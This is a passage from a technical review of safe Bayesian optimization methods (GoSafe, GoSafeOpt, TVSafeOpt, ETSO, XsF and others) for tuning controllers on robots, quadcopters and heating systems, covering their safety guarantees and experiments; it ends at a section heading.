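The first paper tested pure exploration on 100 random functions of two parameters. ISE certified at least as much of the range as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants tried, and about as much as the robotics version of SafeOpt, which, like ISE, needs no Lipschitz constant. The function $e^{-x} + 0.05$ shows how StageOpt can fail when the constant $L$ is poorly chosen. The function is far above the threshold on the left and approaches it on the right. If $L$ is too low, StageOpt counts nearly every setting as an expander and wastes trials on the left. If $L$ is too high, it counts no setting near the threshold as an expander and stops exploring. In a cart-pole task with three parameters, ISE and StageOpt needed similar numbers of trials.

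ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt on 50 random functions of two parameters and in a simulated Furuta pendulum task. It did better on a function designed so that the safe route to the optimum passed very close to the threshold. SafeOpt explored that route efficiently only with a suitable Lipschitz constant, while ISE-BO found the route without one.

ISE-BO also did better when the noise differed between regions. Suppose two settings both have a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 1 at the first and 0.01 at the second. A single trial reduces the variance to 0.5 at the first setting and to 0.01 at the second. The first would need 100 trials to reach the same variance as the second. SafeOpt keeps returning to the noisy setting because its confidence interval stays wide, whereas the information measure accounts for the noise and is higher at the second setting. In tests with four and six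 parameters and two noise levels, ISE-BO extended its safe set further and had lower regret. The method assumes that the user knows how the noise varies, and finding this out on a real machine takes separate measurements.

### Learning only about possible optima

ISE-BO still values information about the safety of any setting, including one that cannot be the optimum. *Transductive Active Learning* removes this kind of waste by first listing the settings that could be both safe and best:

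$$A_n = \big\{\, x : u_n^g(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ u_n^f(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_n} \ell_n^f(x') \,\big\}.$$

This resembles SafeOpt's set of maximizers but includes uncertified settings. One of the paper's two rules, VTL, then tries the certified setting that most reduces the total variance over $A_n$:

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\min_{x \in S_n}\ \sum_{x' \in A_n} \sigma_n^2(x' \mid x),$$

where $\sigma_n^2(x' \mid x)$ is the variance that would remain at $x'$ after a trial at $x$. The other rule, ITL, reduces the entropy over $A_n$ instead. In the example, $A_n$ consists of settings 3 to 6, so information about the left side counts for nothing. Setting 4 is uncertain and closest to settings 5 and 6, so it is the natural first trial.

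VTL and ITL can also account for more than one step of expansion, because they favor trials that reduce uncertainty about a possible optimum, however many steps away it is. The robotics version of SafeOpt counts a setting as an expander only if one good result there would certify a new setting as safe, so it may miss a setting that would help only after two or three trials.

The paper compared VTL and ITL with several versions of SafeOpt and with ISE on two artificial tasks and on tuning a quadcopter controller. VTL and ITL matched or beat the best competitor in all three. SafeOpt was slower in the one-parameter and quadcopter tasks, even with the true Lipschitz constants. ISE did poorly in the two-parameter task because it ignored performance. GoOSE's expansion failed in the one-parameter and quadcopter tasks.

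The possible optima may still surround the safe set, because just outside its edge there are usually settings whose safety no permitted trial can determine. The algorithm cannot measure their performance either, so it cannot rule them out as optima. In the two-parameter task, ITL therefore expanded almost as evenly in all directions as SafeOpt. A variant that weights each setting by its probability of being the best was faster on that task, but slower on tasks where expansion was difficult.

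### How far the rankings depend on the test functions

Max-value entropy search, restricted to the safe set and given no rule for expansion, matched ISE-BO and SafeOpt when performance and safety were the same random function. In such functions, the edge of the safe set is often also a promising place for the optimum, so optimization alone happened to expand the set. When Bottero and colleagues drew the two functions independently, the same method did very poorly. A benchmark that uses one function for both performance and safety therefore cannot show whether an expansion rule is necessary, and the GoOSE comparison used such a benchmark.

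The results also depend on the measure. Average regret penalizes early expansion for the poor values sampled along the way, while the best value found so far ignores them. Most of the tests also come from the inventors of the winning method, and some, such as the artificial tasks in *Transductive Active Learning*, were designed to demonstrate particular shortcomings of earlier algorithms. These tasks show that the shortcomings exist, but not how often a user will encounter them.

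In a hardware test on the industrial positioning stage described earlier, SafeOpt without a grid reached a smaller position error than GoOSE in the same number of rounds. So the lead that the GoOSE paper reports on random functions does not carry over to every problem, though a test on one machine cannot settle which algorithm is better.

Choosing by the structure of the task is the most defensible approach. StageOpt suits tasks with separate or incomparable measurements, and the information rules suit tasks with known, uneven noise. VTL and ITL have the best results where one trial measures everything and expansion takes many trials, but those results come from only three tasks. Newer methods have not adopted any of these as a standard. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, both from 2026, still build on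 SafeOpt's expanders and maximizers.

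## Can the search reach a better optimum in a separate safe region?

SafeOpt and its variants search only the safe region that contains the seed, so they miss any better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can reach such settings in systems such as robots, where a trial takes time and a monitor can stop it before anything breaks. The algorithm tries settings it has not certified as safe and switches to a known safe controller when a trial becomes dangerous.

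### Why SafeOpt stays where it starts

Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024), in *BOATS*, use SafeOpt to suppress pressure oscillations in gas-turbine combustors. They illustrate the problem with one parameter $p$ between 0 and 16, an objective $O$ to minimize and a constraint $C$ that must stay below a limit:

$$O = 100\big(3\sin(2(p+1)^{0.8}) - 0.4p + 7\big),$$

$$C = \frac{10}{(p+2)^{0.4}} + 0.1(p-4)^2\big(1 - 0.7\sin(0.55p)\big) - 4.$$

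The safe settings of $p$ run from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. In the gap between these two regions, $C$ rises from about 4 at the edges to about 5.3. The lowest objective value in the left region is about 101, near $p = 7.5$, while the global minimum is about −155, at $p = 14$ in the right region. SafeOpt started in the left region, found the minimum there and never reached the right region.

With a valid Lipschitz constant, SafeOpt cannot reach a better optimum in a separate safe region, because no chain of safe steps crosses the gap. The robotics version, which uses the GP's lower confidence bounds instead, usually can't either, because with common kernels a trial gives almost no information about distant settings.

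Dharmaputra and colleagues note that a seed in the region with the better optimum would solve the problem, but someone must already know a safe setting there.

### Where separate safe regions occur

Even simple linear systems can have separate safe regions. Take a feedback loop with gain $k$ that is stable when all roots of

$$\lambda^3 + (1+k)\lambda^2 + (1+k)\lambda + (0.5 + 4k)$$

have negative real parts. For positive gains, this is the case when $(1+k)^2 > 0.5 + 4k$, which holds below 0.29 and above 1.71 but not in between. An engineer who starts SafeOpt at a gain of 0.1 will never learn that a gain of 2 also works.

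Delays can also create separate safe regions. One of the controllers in the combustor study delays a microphone signal, multiplies it by a gain and sends it to a loudspeaker. The combustor oscillates at about 200 hertz, so one cycle takes about 5 milliseconds. For a steady oscillation, a delay of 7 milliseconds has the same effect as one of 2 milliseconds, while delays in between may amplify the oscillation. Sukhija and colleagues also found separate safe regions when they tuned the controller of a simulated robot arm.

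### GoSafe: a trial that can be interrupted

SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event that takes a setting and returns a few numbers. A trial on a robot is a sequence of states, where a state $s$ lists quantities such as angles and speeds. GoSafe defines the safety of a trial with setting $x$ and starting state $s_0$ as the smallest margin at any moment,

$$g(x, s_0) = \min_{t \ge 0}\ \bar g(s(t)),$$

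where $\bar g(s)$ is the margin in state $s$, such as the distance to an obstacle.

The algorithm certifies pairs of a setting and a starting state. With a grid over the states and a rounding error of at most $\mu$, the safe set is

$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cup \bigcap_{i}\ \bigcup_{(x,s) \in S_{n-1}} \big\{ (x',s') : \ell_n^{\,i}(x,s) - L_x\|x - x'\| - L_s\big(\|s - s'\| + \mu\big) \ge 0 \big\}.$$

This rule adds a second distance and a second Lipschitz constant to SafeOpt's rule for several constraints. If both constants are 1, $\mu = 0.1$, and a certified pair has a lower limit of 0.8, then a pair whose setting differs by 0.3 and whose state differs by 0.2 is also safe, since $0.8 - 0.3 - (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2$.

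The set serves as a table of backup controllers. Each state in the table has at least one setting that will keep the system safe from there on.

GoSafe builds and uses this table in three stages. The first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the normal starting state. Once the intervals of all expanders and maximizers are narrow enough, the second stage tries certified settings from other starting states, solely to enlarge the table. This can already connect two regions, because medium gains may be unsafe from the normal start but safe from a start closer to the target. A chain of certified pairs can then link the regions by changing the starting state along the way.

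Stage three tries the most uncertain settings outside the safe set, each from a starting state that has a backup. GoSafe monitors the state throughout the trial. If the system reaches the border of the table, where states with a backup lie next to states without one, GoSafe switches to a backup for the current state and records the interrupted trial so as not to repeat it. If the trial ends uninterrupted, GoSafe certifies the new pair of setting and starting state as safe and returns to stage one, which now explores the region around it.

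An interruption does not prove that a setting is unsafe, because the trial might have continued safely through states for which GoSafe had no backup yet. Whenever the table grows, GoSafe rechecks the states where it interrupted a trial. If such a state is no longer on the border, GoSafe removes the trial from its list and may try that setting again.

### What GoSafe guarantees

The safety theorem uses SafeOpt's usual assumptions, applied to functions of both setting and state. It also requires the seeds to be safe by a small margin, to allow for the grid. With the confidence scaling from SafeOpt's version for several constraints, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every state in every trial, including interrupted trials, satisfies every constraint.

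The proof for stage three relies on continuity and the Markov property. Since the state cannot jump, it has to pass through the border before it leaves the table, and the switch happens there. By the Markov property, the system's future depends only on its present state and controller, so the backup works just as well after an untested controller as after a tested one.

GoSafe reaches the global optimum, to within $\epsilon$, if the best setting's trajectory stays inside the region of states that the algorithm can learn safely and doesn't touch its border. Suppose the best controller for a pendulum lets the pole swing far out before catching it, and no known backup controller can recover from that angle. The best controller is safe, but GoSafe will interrupt it every time. Nobody can check the condition before the search, because it depends on the unknown optimum.

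### The pendulum experiment

Baumann and colleagues tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, one for the pole angle and one for the arm angle, each between 0 and 1. Both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of zero. They ran 20 trials of stage one and 100 of stage two, then searched for new regions from the normal starting state only. The backup stopped most of these later trials early and kept the pole balanced. Eventually one trial in a second safe region finished without interruption. SafeOpt steps there led to a slightly better controller than the best one from the first region. They ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never fell.

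For comparison, they ran constrained expected improvement, which allows unsafe trials.

| | GoSafe | Constrained expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 120 before the global search began | 28 and 18 to the best controller |
| Failures | none | 10 and 7 |
| Kernel length scale for the gains | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Best controller | similar | similar |

The two figures for constrained expected improvement come from two independent runs. The method is fast partly because Baumann and colleagues gave it a longer length scale to speed up exploration, so the table does not show how many trials the safety requirement itself adds. The failures did not break this pendulum, but even one might have broken a more fragile machine.

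The experiment is weaker evidence about the theorem and about SafeOpt's limits. Baumann and colleagues used a fixed multiplier of $\beta = 3$, so the probability proved in the theorem does not apply. Twenty trials may also have been too few to explore the first region fully, because with a length scale of 0.01 each trial reveals little about controller gains more than a few hundredths away. SafeOpt might therefore find a better controller there than the one from stage one, which they describe as the best it can find.

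### GoSafeOpt: backups from every safe trial

Stage two limits GoSafe to systems with few state dimensions because it needs a grid over settings and states together. A robot arm whose hand has three position and three velocity coordinates has six state dimensions. With 10 values for each, the states alone would require a million grid points. Sukhija and colleagues put GoSafe's practical limit at about three state dimensions.

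The GoSafeOpt algorithm drops stage two. When a certified setting completes a trial, the system has passed through many states and remained safe after each of them. By the Markov property, the same setting would keep the system safe from any of those states, however the system reached it. Every state recorded in a safe trial therefore has a backup controller, without extra trials. The algorithm alternates between SafeOpt steps, which collect these backups, and global trials, which use them.

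The trigger now has to work with a list of recorded states instead of a grid. Let $\Xi$ be the furthest the state can move between two measurements. A global trial may continue from state $s$ only if the list contains a setting $x_b$ and a state $s_b$ with

$$\ell_n^{\,i}(x_b) \ \ge\ L_s\big(\|s - s_b\| + \Xi\big) \quad \text{for every constraint } i.$$

Otherwise GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin. Suppose $L_s = 1$, $\Xi = 0.1$ and a backup has a lower bound of 0.5 on its safety margin. The trial may continue while the state is within 0.4 of a state recorded with that backup. If the next measurement puts the distance at 0.45, GoSafeOpt intervenes, and the backup still has a margin of at least $0.5 - 0.45 = 0.05$. Including $\Xi$ keeps the margin from running out between two measurements.

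This calculation is fast enough to run during a trial, because the algorithm computes the lower limits beforehand and then only measures distances. But it requires a bound on $\Xi$, which Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to estimate. It also works only for constraints that apply to each moment separately. With a limit on total energy use, for example, the parts of a trial before and after the switch could each stay within the limit but together exceed it.

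The safety theorem is the same as GoSafe's, apart from the added assumption about $\Xi$. GoSafeOpt finds the global optimum to within $\epsilon$ after finitely many trials if the optimum becomes reachable by SafeOpt steps from some certified setting. This can happen when a single setting in the better region produces a trajectory close enough to recorded states for the trial to finish, even if the backups did not at first cover the optimum's own trajectory. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this is common in practice, because good controllers tend to pass through states similar to those of other safe controllers. Their argument is plausible for a robot following a fixed path, but less so for a task with several very different solutions.

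### The robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka robot arm with seven joints, first in simulation. In a task with two parameters, the arm had to reach a target position. A grid search, possible only because simulated failures do no harm, showed that the safe settings formed separate regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed, which was already close to the best setting in its region. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the optimum found by the grid search. On average, 99.9 percent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, or about four unsafe trials in 4,000. SafeOpt had no unsafe trials. The failures occurred during GoSafeOpt's SafeOpt steps, not its global trials, and Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would fail in a similar way if it started in the other region.

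In a second simulated task, with four parameters and seven state dimensions, the arm had to follow a path quickly without straying from it. GoSafeOpt again found better controllers than SafeOpt (here the particle-swarm version), and neither had an unsafe trial in 20 runs. Constrained expected improvement performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

On the real arm, the algorithm tuned three stiffness values while the hand moved along a path near a wall. The arm reported its state 250 times a second, and the algorithm checked the trigger 100 times a second. Three runs of 50 trials had no violations. In one global trial, the hand moved towards the wall and a backup turned it away. The best setting made the arm 20 percent stiffer than the manufacturer's default in two directions, which was the upper end of the search range. With this setting, the arm tracked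 the path more accurately.

The hardware result does not prove that GoSafeOpt moved from one safe region to another, because Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the safe regions were separate in this task. SafeOpt might have reached the same settings with more trials. In that case, the global trials only reached them sooner within a single region, which would still be useful with a budget of 50 trials.

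The experiments also departed from the theory. The multiplier was fixed at 4 in the first simulation and at 3 in the other tasks. The trigger used distance tolerances based on the kernel, and the algorithm switched between local and global trials after a set number of steps instead of waiting for the local search to finish. The timing of the switch matters because early global trials have few backups. In a one-parameter example, the search reached the optimum sooner with 5 local steps at a time than with 10, but with only 1 it got stuck at a poor setting.

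### Later methods

Recent methods for tuning a few parameters mostly share SafeOpt's inability to reach a separate safe region. Those in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* both expand outwards from a safe seed and have no step for crossing a gap between safe regions.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed the backup idea further. *ActSafe* (2024) learns a model of the system and guarantees safety in every episode. Its guarantee of near-optimal performance, much like SafeOpt's, covers only the policies it can reach from its safe start in a limited number of expansions.

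Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove that their algorithm, SOOPER, converges to the best safe policy overall. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy learned from old data or a simulator, and keeps it as a backup. The constraint is a budget for the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs counting less. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the backup afterwards. Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has cost 6 so far. SOOPER takes the action if the estimate for the rest is 3, but switches to the backup if it is 5. Because SOOPER keeps a running total, it can handle accumulated costs, which GoSafeOpt cannot.

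SOOPER needs a much stronger backup than GoSafe does. In every state, the expected future cost of the backup must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. Roughly, this means the backup can continue safely whenever the best policy can, so once the model is accurate, the algorithm has little reason to interrupt the best policy. A backup that works only near the starting state would not meet this condition. The proof also assumes a known norm bound and known Lipschitz constants for the system's dynamics, and these numbers are still hard to justify. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods on simulated benchmarks, and they also tested it on real hardware.

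### What crossing a gap requires

Bottero and colleagues state that finding the global optimum is generally impossible without trying an unsafe setting. GoSafe is consistent with this because it starts trials that would end badly and then stops them. This requires that danger builds up gradually and shows in the measured state, that the sensors are fast enough to detect it, and that the controller can still recover at that point. A balancing pole meets these conditions, but an injected drug does not, because nobody can withdraw the dose once the patient reacts badly.

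When a trial can't be stopped, the search needs information about the separate region from a source other than a chain of safe trials. This can be a second seed, data from a related task, or a known form for the safety function, such as a linear one. A smoothness bound alone is not enough. Without such information, the search can reach the region only by risking failed trials.

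## What happens when conditions change during or between searches?

The algorithms described so far assume that a setting gives the same result, apart from noise, every time the machine runs it. Changes in weather, load and wear break this assumption, and the remedy depends on whether the change can be measured before a trial. A thermometer gives the outdoor temperature before each trial of a heating controller, so the model can take the temperature as an extra input, called a context. There is usually no sensor for wear in a bearing, so the algorithm has to allow for functions that drift with time.

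### Contexts

Berkenkamp and colleagues extend SafeOpt-MC, their version for several constraints, with a context $z$. The kernel becomes a product of one kernel over settings and one over contexts:

$$k\big((x,z),(x',z')\big) = k_x(x,x')\;k_z(z,z').$$

Two results are therefore strongly related only if both the settings and the contexts are similar. In the one-gain example from the beginning, a trial at gain 1 scored 1.5, and with $\beta = 2$ the lower limit was 0.12 at gain 1.5 and −0.80 at gain 2. Suppose the trial took place at 0 °C and the context kernel is a squared exponential with a length scale of 10 degrees. A change of 5 degrees then affects the prediction as much as a change of half a unit of gain. At 5 °C, the lower limit for gain 1 is 0.12, so the algorithm may still use it. At 10 °C, the limit is −0.80, so the algorithm may not use gain 1, even though it worked at 0 °C.

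Each context has its own safe set $S_t(z)$. The version with a Lipschitz constant certifies settings by starting from ones already safe in the same context, so a context without a seed never gains a safe setting. The version that relies on the GP's lower limits can certify settings in a new context, but only if that context is similar to earlier ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that every context encountered has at least one certified setting. The user can supply a seed for each context or let the algorithm stop for expert input when it has no safe setting.

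Under this assumption, the safety guarantee covers all contexts together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The information gain in $\beta_t$ now counts what the trials could reveal across settings and contexts. Convergence applies to each context separately and depends on $N(z)$, the number of rounds in which that context has occurred:

$$\frac{N(z)}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_{(q+1)N(z)}(z)} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0(z))|+1\big)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

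Trials in other contexts make this condition harder to meet, because they increase $\beta_t$ without adding to $N(z)$. In practice they usually help, because the shared model learns from them, but the bound doesn't account for this. It also doesn't cover a context that never repeats exactly, such as a temperature measured to many decimal places.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used speed as the context for the quadrotor that flew a circle at one metre per second. They kept the earlier data and always chose the highest speed for which there was a setting that the model predicted to be safe. They raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second, beyond which the tracking error would have exceeded its limit. The best settings made slower corrections at higher speeds. The experimenters could approach difficult contexts gradually because they controlled the speed, which they could not do with a context such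 as the weather.

### A heated room and a walking robot

In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) tuned two gains of a radiator controller with outdoor temperature as the context. Each trial took a day. They minimized warm-up time, overshoot, valve movement and energy use, weighted equally, with safety limits on the first three. They ran the tests in a Siemens simulator of a 25 m² room, using weather measured in Zug, Switzerland, from October 2016 to March 2017.

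| Method | Median cost reduction over the season |
|---|---|
| Controller adapted with a simple room model | 13% |
| Bayesian optimization | 24% |
| With context | 28% |
| With context and safety limits | 32% |

The 32 percent figure compares the combined cost, not energy use, with that of the fixed gains Siemens used at the time. The safety limits improved the result because the unrestricted contextual search spent its first weeks on high-cost settings. Fiducioso and colleagues don't report how often the constraints were violated. They dropped SafeOpt's expanders because exploration took so long that a whole heating season ended with poor performance. Their rule instead picks the setting with the lowest plausible cost inside the safe set. It carries the same risk of getting stuck as SAFE-UCB, though it did not get stuck here.

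At the end of the season, the safe gains at −5 °C differed from those at +5 °C. A search without context that had collected data only in mild weather would have used the same safe set on the first cold day.

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied the idea to a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The context was the gait, which they described with five numbers such as the length of a stride and the timing of each leg. They extended GoSafeOpt to give each gait its own safe set and backup controllers. On the real robot, the algorithm tuned the gains for a trot and a crawl in 50 learning steps without an unsafe trial. It also suggested reasonable gains for two gaits it had never tried, a flying trot and a pronk, in which all four feet leave the ground together. The runs started from gains the researchers had roughly tuned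 by hand, so an expert still had to find the first safe setting.

### Why the safe set has to shrink

Time can also serve as a context, but Stenger and colleagues point out that it only increases, so each value occurs once. The convergence result for contexts is then useless because it relies on contexts recurring. The safety result would require a certified setting at every moment, which drift makes uncertain.

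The original SafeOpt never reduces its lower limit on a setting's safety margin, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a setting has a true margin of 0.65 and a lower limit of 0.6, and wear reduces the margin by 0.1 per round. After seven rounds the true margin is −0.05, but SafeOpt still uses a lower limit of 0.6. The version that uses only the current GP can shrink its safe set, but it weights last month's measurements the same as today's.

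*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) used a kernel over time to give recent observations more weight than older ones. This has the same effect as a context kernel. If the time kernel is a squared exponential with a length scale of 15 rounds, the trial at gain 1 keeps that gain's lower limit above 0 for eight rounds. In the ninth, the limit falls to −0.07, although there were no bad observations.

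### TVSafeOpt: certificates with an expiry date

A limit on the speed of the drift shows more explicitly how long a setting will stay safe. Let $\Delta_t$ be the most that any of the functions can change at a fixed setting between rounds $t$ and $t+1$. If a setting is guaranteed to be at least 0.6 above the threshold and the drift is at most 0.1 per round, the setting stays safe for six more rounds, but in the seventh it could be 0.1 below the threshold.

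Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, combine this limit with a time kernel in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. Before intersecting an old interval with the new one, it widens the old one by the possible drift:

$$C_t(x) = \big(C_{t-1}(x) \oplus [-\Delta_{t-1},\, \Delta_{t-1}]\big) \cap Q_t(x),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the interval grows by $\Delta_{t-1}$ at both ends. The safe set is

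$$S_t = \bigcap_i \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{\, x' : \ell_t^{\,i}(x) - L\,d(x,x') - \Delta_t \ge 0 \,\big\}.$$

The rule subtracts one extra round of drift as a margin, so certificates expire one round earlier than in the simple count. The table tracks the same setting and a neighbour 0.3 away, assuming $L = 1$ and no new information from later trials.

| Rounds since the limit was 0.6 | Lower limit now | Tried setting certified | Neighbour certified |
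|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.0 | no | no |

As the confidence intervals widen, the safe set shrinks towards the settings with the largest safety margins unless new trials renew it. TVSafeOpt chooses trials as SafeOpt does, so it returns to old settings once their intervals have widened, but the selection rule is not designed to keep the safe set from becoming empty. If the set does become empty, the algorithm stops, and a machine that has to keep running needs a safe setting from another source.

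Under the safety theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting in each round's safe set meets all constraints in that round. The theorem requires a norm bound for the functions over settings and time together, the Lipschitz constant $L$, and a valid $\Delta_t$ for every round. The algorithm also starts each seed's interval at $\Delta_0$, so a seed must exceed the threshold by one round of drift, although the stated assumption requires only a positive margin.

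The optimality theorem is much weaker. It applies only once the functions have stopped changing, and it compares the result with the best setting in $\bar R_{\epsilon + \bar\Delta}(S_0)$, where $\bar\Delta$ bounds the total drift over the run. With 20 rounds of drift at 0.1, $\bar\Delta$ is at least 2. Any setting that helps extend this region then needs a margin above 2, so on a machine with margins around 0.6, the region contains only the seeds.

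### How TVSafeOpt performed

The first test had two parameters and a disc-shaped safe region that moved away and back every 50 rounds, so the seed was sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt treated the seed as safe throughout. At the three moments that Li and colleagues show, TVSafeOpt's safe sets lay inside the true safe region, but SafeOpt's did not. TVSafeOpt also had 77.3 percent less cumulative regret than SafeOpt.

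The second test simulated three gas compressors that share a changing demand while using as little power as possible. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9 percent fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40.0 percent less of the true safe region, and its cumulative regret was 74.9 percent higher. Some of SafeOpt's advantage may come from settings it wrongly considered safe.

The 73.9 percent reduction still left some unsafe settings, which the theorem allows only in a fraction $\delta$ of runs. The experiments used a practical version with no Lipschitz constant for settings or for time, because both are hard to estimate. This version certifies a setting when the GP's current lower limit is at or above the threshold, so certifications expire only because of the time kernel. The tests therefore support letting old data fade, but they do not test the rule with $\Delta_t$.

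Some loss of performance under drift is likely even without safety constraints. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) bounds the average regret of GP-UCB when the drift never stops. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound for the squared exponential kernel grows with the fourth root of the drift rate, so drift must be 16 times slower to halve the bound. Running more trials does not bring the bound to zero.

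### Restarting after a detected change

Some changes come suddenly and rarely, as when a robot picks up a load. A $\Delta_t$ large enough to cover such a jump would make every certificate expire at once. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, set no limit on the drift and watch for measurements that disagree with the model. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), signals a change when

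$$|y_t - \mu_{t-1}(x_t)| \ >\ c_t\,\big(\sigma_{t-1}(x_t) + \sigma_n\big),$$

where $c_t$ grows slowly with the number of rounds since the last restart. ETSO then discards its old data apart from the latest measurement, runs a backup controller, sets a new safety threshold relative to the backup's performance, and starts SafeOpt again from there. After a fixed number of learning rounds it settles on the best predicted setting, but the trigger stays active.

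The trigger is least sensitive while the algorithm explores, because SafeOpt tends to choose settings with a large $\sigma$. In their experiments, Holzapfel and colleagues weighted $\sigma$ by 3/4 and $\sigma_n$ by 1/4 to catch more changes. With these weights, $c_t = 4$ and $\sigma_n = 0.1$, a deviation must exceed 0.4 at a setting with $\sigma = 0.1$ but 1.6 at a setting with $\sigma = 0.5$, where the trigger would miss a performance drop of 1.

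Holzapfel and colleagues prove that ETSO stays safe under two assumptions. The first is that the backup controller is safe in all conditions that can occur. The second is that the trigger detects every relevant change, and that the setting in use when the change happens does not cause a failure in the new conditions. This last requirement assumes that the most dangerous trial is safe, since the algorithm can detect a change only by running a setting under it. Where this is unrealistic, they suggest adding a monitor that can interrupt a trial, as in GoSafe.

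ETSO and two forms of SafeOpt each tuned four gains of a small Crazyflie quadcopter. In one simulated test, the gains of a lower-level controller dropped to 0.65 times their original values halfway through 60 flights. SafeOpt crashed in all 50 runs when it kept exploring after the change. It had no crashes when it stopped exploring after 15 flights, and neither did ETSO. On the real quadcopter, with a factor of 0.40, each form of SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs and ETSO in none. The hardware result is weak evidence, because if two crashes fell at random among 20 runs, ten with SafeOpt and ten with ETSO, both would fall in the SafeOpt runs about a quarter of the time. The simulation is more convincing, and it shows that the danger comes mainly from continuing to explore with an outdated safe set.

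ETSO avoided a needless restart when a change of flight path barely affected performance. The same tolerance is a drawback under slow drift, because each measurement may stay below the trigger threshold while the safety margin shrinks. Expiring certificates handle slow drift better, provided that the drift rate has a known bound.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also combines SafeOpt with changepoint detection, for decisions that have a standard of care or another safe policy to fall back on.

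### Several learners at once

Conditions can also change because other machines are learning. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) considers a group of agents, such as vehicles in a convoy, that share one reward and tune their controllers at the same time. Each agent knows only its own parameters and those of its direct neighbours. The reward function is fixed, but it seems to drift to a single agent because the same known parameters give different results when distant agents change theirs.

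Each agent therefore runs a SafeOpt-type search with a time kernel and predicts the reward one round ahead. Tokmak and colleagues designed the kernel around the expected course of a safe search, in which the agents begin cautiously, make larger changes once their safe sets have grown, and settle towards the end. To match this, the kernel adds a rough component to a smooth one and gives the rough part most weight in the middle of the run.

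The method worked in numerical examples and a simulated convoy but was not tested on hardware. Its safety depends on knowing a bound on the norm of the reward as each agent sees it over time. That bound is harder to justify than the usual one because it depends on what the other agents will try.

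## What is gained by tolerating some violations?

A search that may fail a few times can try settings that SafeOpt has to avoid. It can cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one, skip trials that serve only to show that neighbouring settings are safe, and sometimes do without assumptions that nobody can check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an industrial drilling machine. A few bad settings may break drill bits, but the operator learns how to drill faster.

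Constrained Bayesian optimization also allows failures, but puts no limit on them. Several later methods limit the number of failures, their total severity, the reward lost compared with a familiar policy, or the share of trials that fail.

### A fixed number of failures

The excursion search algorithm, XsF, receives a budget of trials and a budget of failures. It needs no safe seed. In each round it requires the next setting to be safe with at least probability $\rho_t$ under the GP, and it adjusts $\rho_t$ according to what remains of the two budgets. With $z_t = \Phi^{-1}(\rho_t)$, the adjustment is

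$$z_{t+1} = z_t + (z_{\text{safe}} - z_t)\,\frac{e_t}{b_t} + (z_{\text{risk}} - z_t)\,\frac{b_t}{2r_t},$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ failed and 0 otherwise, $b_t$ is the number of failures left and $r_t$ the number of trials left. The two targets $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{risk}}$ correspond to probabilities of 99 and 1 percent. A failure pushes the requirement up, more strongly when few failures remain. The last term pulls it down in every round, more strongly when the failure budget is large for the number of trials left.

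Suppose the requirement is 90 percent and 50 trials remain. With five failures left in the budget, a safe trial lowers the requirement to 86 percent. A failure that leaves only one more raises it to 99 percent. XsF can jump to new regions once the requirement falls to 50 percent or less, because it then drops the requirement and multiplies its acquisition rule by the probability of safety, as constrained expected improvement does.

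XsF uses the failure budget to guide its search, but no theorem guarantees that it stays within that budget. Once the budget is used up, XsF requires each remaining trial to be safe with 99 percent probability. If 50 trials remained and each carried the full 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one more failure would be 39 percent, even if the GP were correct.

Marco and colleagues tested XsF on two standard functions with 100 planned trials and a budget of 10 failures. They stopped the two competing methods, which ignore the budget, when it ran out. With six parameters, XsF averaged 90 safe trials, compared with 68 and 61 for the others, and came closer to the optimum. With ten parameters, it averaged only 28, compared with 15 and 16, so it too must have used up its failures early. XsF also found a better controller than its competitors for a simulated cart-pole, with a budget of 15 failures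 in 100 trials. None of these tests included SafeOpt, so they show that XsF uses its permitted failures better than constrained methods do, but not how much it gains over a strict search.

### Crashes that return no data

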